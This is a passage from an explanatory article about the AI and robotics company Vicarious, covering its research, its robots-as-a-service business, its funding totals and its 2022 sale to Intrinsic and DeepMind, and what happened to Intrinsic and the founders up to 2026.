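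The experiment was also much easier than learning from a screen. The researchers gave Schema Networks a list of objects, with every pixel labelled as part of a brick, the paddle, a wall or the ball. The program had to learn which labels mattered, but it didn't have to find the objects, which was the problem RCN was meant to solve. The game involved no chance and no uncertainty about where anything was, and the learning method couldn't handle contradictory examples. The researchers acknowledged these simplifications and planned to remove them in later work. They also noted that object information could help deep networks generalise, so some of the advantage came from the input.

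### The timetable and the road AI took

George forecast in 2011 that human-like intelligence would arrive in about 2026. Phoenix told Scientific American in 2013 that Vicarious didn't expect to demonstrate "full AI" before 2028. By 2017, the company's published achievements were RCN, a program that read distorted letters, and another program that played variations of Breakout using labelled objects as input. Both were serious research, but they were a long way from a machine that could learn most of what people learn. The company called RCN "one small step on the long path" that year.

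Vicarious remained convinced that deep learning was the wrong path. In 2020 George and colleagues compared each deep network to an animal that evolved for a narrow niche, such as a frog that is very good at catching flies. They argued that general intelligence needs a rich internal model of the world that can be used to answer many kinds of question. They thought researchers were putting too many resources into neural networks, and that models like RCN would probably win in the longer term because they needed less data and coped better with unfamiliar situations. But they expected neural networks to contribute to an eventual solution, mainly by speeding up learning and inference.

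The field instead advanced through the approach Phoenix had dismissed as brute force. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, images and computer code. They can do a wide range of intellectual work, so George's date now looks much more reasonable than it did in 2017, though his method contributed little to that progress. Vicarious's work provided good evidence of deep networks' weaknesses but very little indication of how capable they would become.

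RCN has a successor in George's own research, though in neuroscience rather than mainstream AI. *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (George, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) proposed how circuits in the brain might carry out RCN's calculations. George, by then at Google DeepMind, published a much more detailed version with colleagues in 2025. In their simulations, the model filled in the edges of shapes that weren't drawn, as people do with certain optical illusions. It also recognised objects better when parts of them were covered than when the same parts were erased, as people do. George and colleagues offer the circuit as a starting point for experiments on the brain, and still name building artificial general intelligence as one of the goals of such work.

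## From research lab to robots to Alphabet

In 2017 Vicarious published Schema Networks and the *Science* paper, and turned to robots. On 25 July it announced a $50 million Series C. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, led the round, and the firm's chief technology officer, Sven Strohband, joined Vicarious's board. In the press release, Vicarious described its product as "artificial general intelligence for robots". Khosla said that robots had been dexterous enough for many jobs for more than a decade, but still relied on expensive hand-written software and high-precision parts. George thought robotics suited the company's research because a robot has to understand causes and cope with uncertainty.

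A conventional factory robot can fail when a part arrives slightly out of place. The altered Breakout games had posed a simple version of this problem.

Phoenix said Vicarious was about to start field tests with customers and that the $50 million would last until it had a commercial product, according to Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017). Sceptics pointed out that the company had published few papers and released no products in seven years. Phoenix replied that it had always planned to sell something but had to do a lot of applied research first. Vicarious had about 50 employees by then and wouldn't name its customers, according to VentureBeat's *Khosla Ventures leads 50 million investment in Vicarious AI tech* (2017).

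### Robots by the piece

The first robot lines were running by March 2020, when Vicarious (2020) announced that it was serving several companies in North America. Robots using the same software library could pack dog toys and make-up, assemble circuit board components, stack boxes on pallets and tend metalworking machines. Users built each job from commands such as "Pick up an object from a conveyor".

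The company also changed how customers paid. Vicarious said that manufacturers price an average industrial robot for 17.5 years of work at 16 hours a day, six days a week, which is far too long for a factory that changes its products every season. Vicarious instead supplied robots as a service, installing and maintaining them for a recurring fee based on how many parts they produced. Phoenix told the payments news site PYMNTS in July 2020 that a company with too many holiday orders could use the robots for the season and then return them. This moved much of the risk to Vicarious, which had to pay for engineering and installation before it earned anything from a production line.

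The best-documented customer is Pitney Bowes, which runs warehouses for online retailers. It had trouble finding enough temporary workers and didn't want to spend a large sum on robots up front. Vicarious' *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020) describes how the robots took loose items from bins and placed them in moving subscription boxes. Each month they had to handle about 15 new products and 200 combinations of items. Vicarious reported savings of about 35 percent per unit within a few months. The robots did all the packing but did not yet stack the finished boxes on pallets.

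Vicarious' *Case Studies* also describes Shastha Foods, which cut its labour costs by 27 percent, and Case Mason, which used the robots to pack more than 500,000 kits for the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Case Mason's labour hours fell by 80 percent, but its packing costs fell by only 25 percent, presumably because much of the wage savings went to Vicarious in fees. These figures come from marketing material, so they probably show the company's better results. But they show that Vicarious had a working product and paying customers, neither of which it had when Musk invested.

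It is less clear how much the product drew on the previous decade's research. Vicarious attributed the Pitney Bowes lines to "proprietary machine vision and AI algorithms" and didn't specify whether these included RCN.

Vicarious changed how it described itself as its business changed. In 2014 Phoenix talked about a computer that thinks like a person. By 2020 the company called itself a "full-service robotic integrator", meaning a firm that sets up robots for factories and warehouses. Its sales page, *Bring intelligent automation to your business*, offered "zero up front CapEx" and savings from the first day, and did not mention AGI.

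Elsewhere on its website, though, Vicarious still called AGI "the finish line". A chart compared its plan with those of SpaceX, which launched satellites as a step towards Mars, and Amazon, which began as a bookshop. Vicarious would start with industrial jobs, move on to general-purpose robots and end with human-level AI. An investor watching for dangerous AI could still have learned something from a company with this plan, but more and more of its business news would have been about packing boxes.

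### How much Vicarious raised

Published funding totals more than doubled between 2017 and the sale in 2022, although Vicarious announced no large round in that time.

| Date | Total raised | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $122 million | Axios |
| July 2017 | $138 million | PitchBook, a database of private companies |
| March 2020 | over $150 million | Vicarious |
| By April 2022 | over $250 million | Vicarious |

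The lowest total is the sum of the rounds with published amounts, as listed in Wellfound's *Vicarious AI Funding Information*. PitchBook's extra $16 million could be money from investors who didn't disclose their amounts, such as Bezos and the others who joined in April 2014, or Samsung and Wipro. It could also include a convertible, a loan that can turn into shares, which the database startups.one.gob.es lists without giving its size. Nobody has published a breakdown that confirms either explanation.

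The company's March 2020 figure is only slightly higher than PitchBook's. The next $100 million is harder to explain, since neither Wellfound nor startups.one.gob.es lists an amount for any funding after 2017. Vicarious may have raised a large round privately, and a business that installs robots before customers pay for them would have needed the money. It may also have started counting something it had previously left out, such as loans. Many later articles repeat the $250 million, as does Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix*, a biography of the co-founder, but the figure probably came from the company in every case.

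New shares would have reduced Musk's percentage of the company unless he bought some of them. For example, if a company held two rounds and each time sold new shares equal to 20 percent of the enlarged company, an investor who owned 1 percent and bought none would end up with 0.64 percent (1 × 0.8 × 0.8). Phoenix told VentureBeat that earlier investors had joined the 2017 round but refused to name them, so it is unclear whether Musk was among them.

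### The sale to Alphabet

In April 2022 Intrinsic announced that it had "agreed to acquire the business of Vicarious". Intrinsic had spent five and a half years inside X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects, before becoming a separate Alphabet company in July 2021. It wanted to make industrial robots easier to program. Teaching a robot a new task, such as welding car panels together, can take hundreds of hours of programming, according to X's *Intrinsic*.

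The deal split Vicarious between Intrinsic and DeepMind. Phoenix became Intrinsic's chief product officer and chief revenue officer, and brought a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff. George and a smaller team joined the researchers at DeepMind. Intrinsic didn't say how many people went to each company. On a personal website, George likewise writes that the robotics business merged with Intrinsic and the research team joined DeepMind "to accelerate progress toward AGI".

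Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the acquisition "slightly strange" because of this division in *Import AI 293*, a May 2022 issue of his newsletter. He described Vicarious as a laboratory that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. The split looks less strange given that Vicarious had also come to install robots for customers. Intrinsic could use the people who had done that work, but had less obvious use for a group studying how the brain works.

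Neither side published the acquisition price, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), and The American Bazaar still described it as undisclosed in 2026. Nobody outside the deal can calculate Musk's return, because the price, the amount he paid and the number of shares he held are all unknown to them.

The sale price could have been below the $250 million, because startups sometimes sell for less than they have raised. Venture investors' preferred shares usually let them get their money back before founders and employees receive anything for their ordinary shares. If Vicarious had sold $250 million of such shares, all with equal priority, and the sale had left $100 million for shareholders, each investor would have recovered 40 cents on the dollar. At a much higher price, they could have made a large profit. The venture firm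 Fifty Years later called the acquisition successful, but it was announcing that Phoenix was joining the firm, and it gave no figures.

### What happens to a shareholder's view

A sale normally ends whatever access an investor's shares provided. In a merger, the buyer takes over the whole company, and the old shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer. Their votes and information rights in the old company end when the deal closes. A buyer can instead purchase the company's assets, such as its software, equipment and customer contracts. The old company then pays its debts from the proceeds and distributes what is left. Its shareholders keep their rights until it closes down, but the work they wanted to watch has moved to the buyer.

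Intrinsic's phrase "the business of Vicarious" could refer to a purchase of assets or loosely describe a merger. The Department of Labor's *Form 5500* (2023), an annual return for the company's retirement plan, doesn't show which it was. Vicarious FPC, Inc. was still filing under its own name in September 2023, as either a company that had sold its assets or a subsidiary of the buyer might do. The plan had 175 active participants at the start of 2022 and two at the end, after the company closed it on 1 September.

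If Musk still held his Vicarious shares and received cash for them, his formal connection with the technology ended with the sale. If he received Alphabet shares instead, he would have learned little about the technology from Alphabet's accounts. In 2022 Alphabet reported the results of Intrinsic and its other small companies together, under the heading Other Bets, so shareholders could not see separate results for the work of Vicarious, a company of fewer than 200 people.

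Musk had invested early in both of the AI companies he named on CNBC in 2014, and both now belonged to Google or its parent. George's team joined DeepMind, which Musk had tried to stop Google from buying. Musk had meanwhile helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The team's move probably did little to change the balance between the companies, since the team was small and DeepMind was already one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

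### Into Google

On 25 February 2026, Google brought Intrinsic into its core operations. Intrinsic, which had bought Vicarious's robotics business, had until then been a separate Alphabet company. It said that it would remain "a distinct group within Google", use Google's Gemini models and cloud computing, and work closely with Google DeepMind.

Intrinsic's main product is Flowstate, a website where developers build and simulate robot applications from ready-made "skills", such as identifying a part or inserting it into a machine. At a trade fair in June, the company showed a design for a modular robot station. Dotson (2026) reports in *Intrinsic unveils next-gen accessible modular automated industrial AI robotic assembly* that Intrinsic was working with firms that set up computer-controlled machine tools.

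Flowstate's skills resemble the commands that Vicarious customers could arrange into a job in 2020. Former Vicarious staff may well have contributed to these skills, especially as Phoenix was in charge of products. But Intrinsic had been developing software for the same purpose for years before it bought Vicarious, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. Intrinsic hasn't publicly identified any current product as coming from Vicarious. It also doesn't appear to have kept the business of running robots for customers at a price per piece. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026), Intrinsic develops software that makes other companies' robots easier to use.

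Both founders later left. Phoenix spent about a year integrating Vicarious with Intrinsic and DeepMind, then became a partner at Fifty Years, which invests in young science and technology companies. He was the first partner the firm hired from outside, and he set a ten-year goal of helping far more people start such companies.

George's departure from Google DeepMind became public on the day that Intrinsic joined Google. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced that George would be head of AI at Astera, a research organisation that Jed McCaleb co-founded. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who had worked with George on RCN, moved with him. McCaleb argues that AI research focuses too much on scaling up one kind of neural network and neglects ideas from the brain, much as George and Phoenix argued when they started Vicarious. Astera has committed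 more than $1 billion over ten years to neuroscience and AGI, about four times what Vicarious said it had raised in total. It also plans to share its research openly, which Vicarious had been slow to do.
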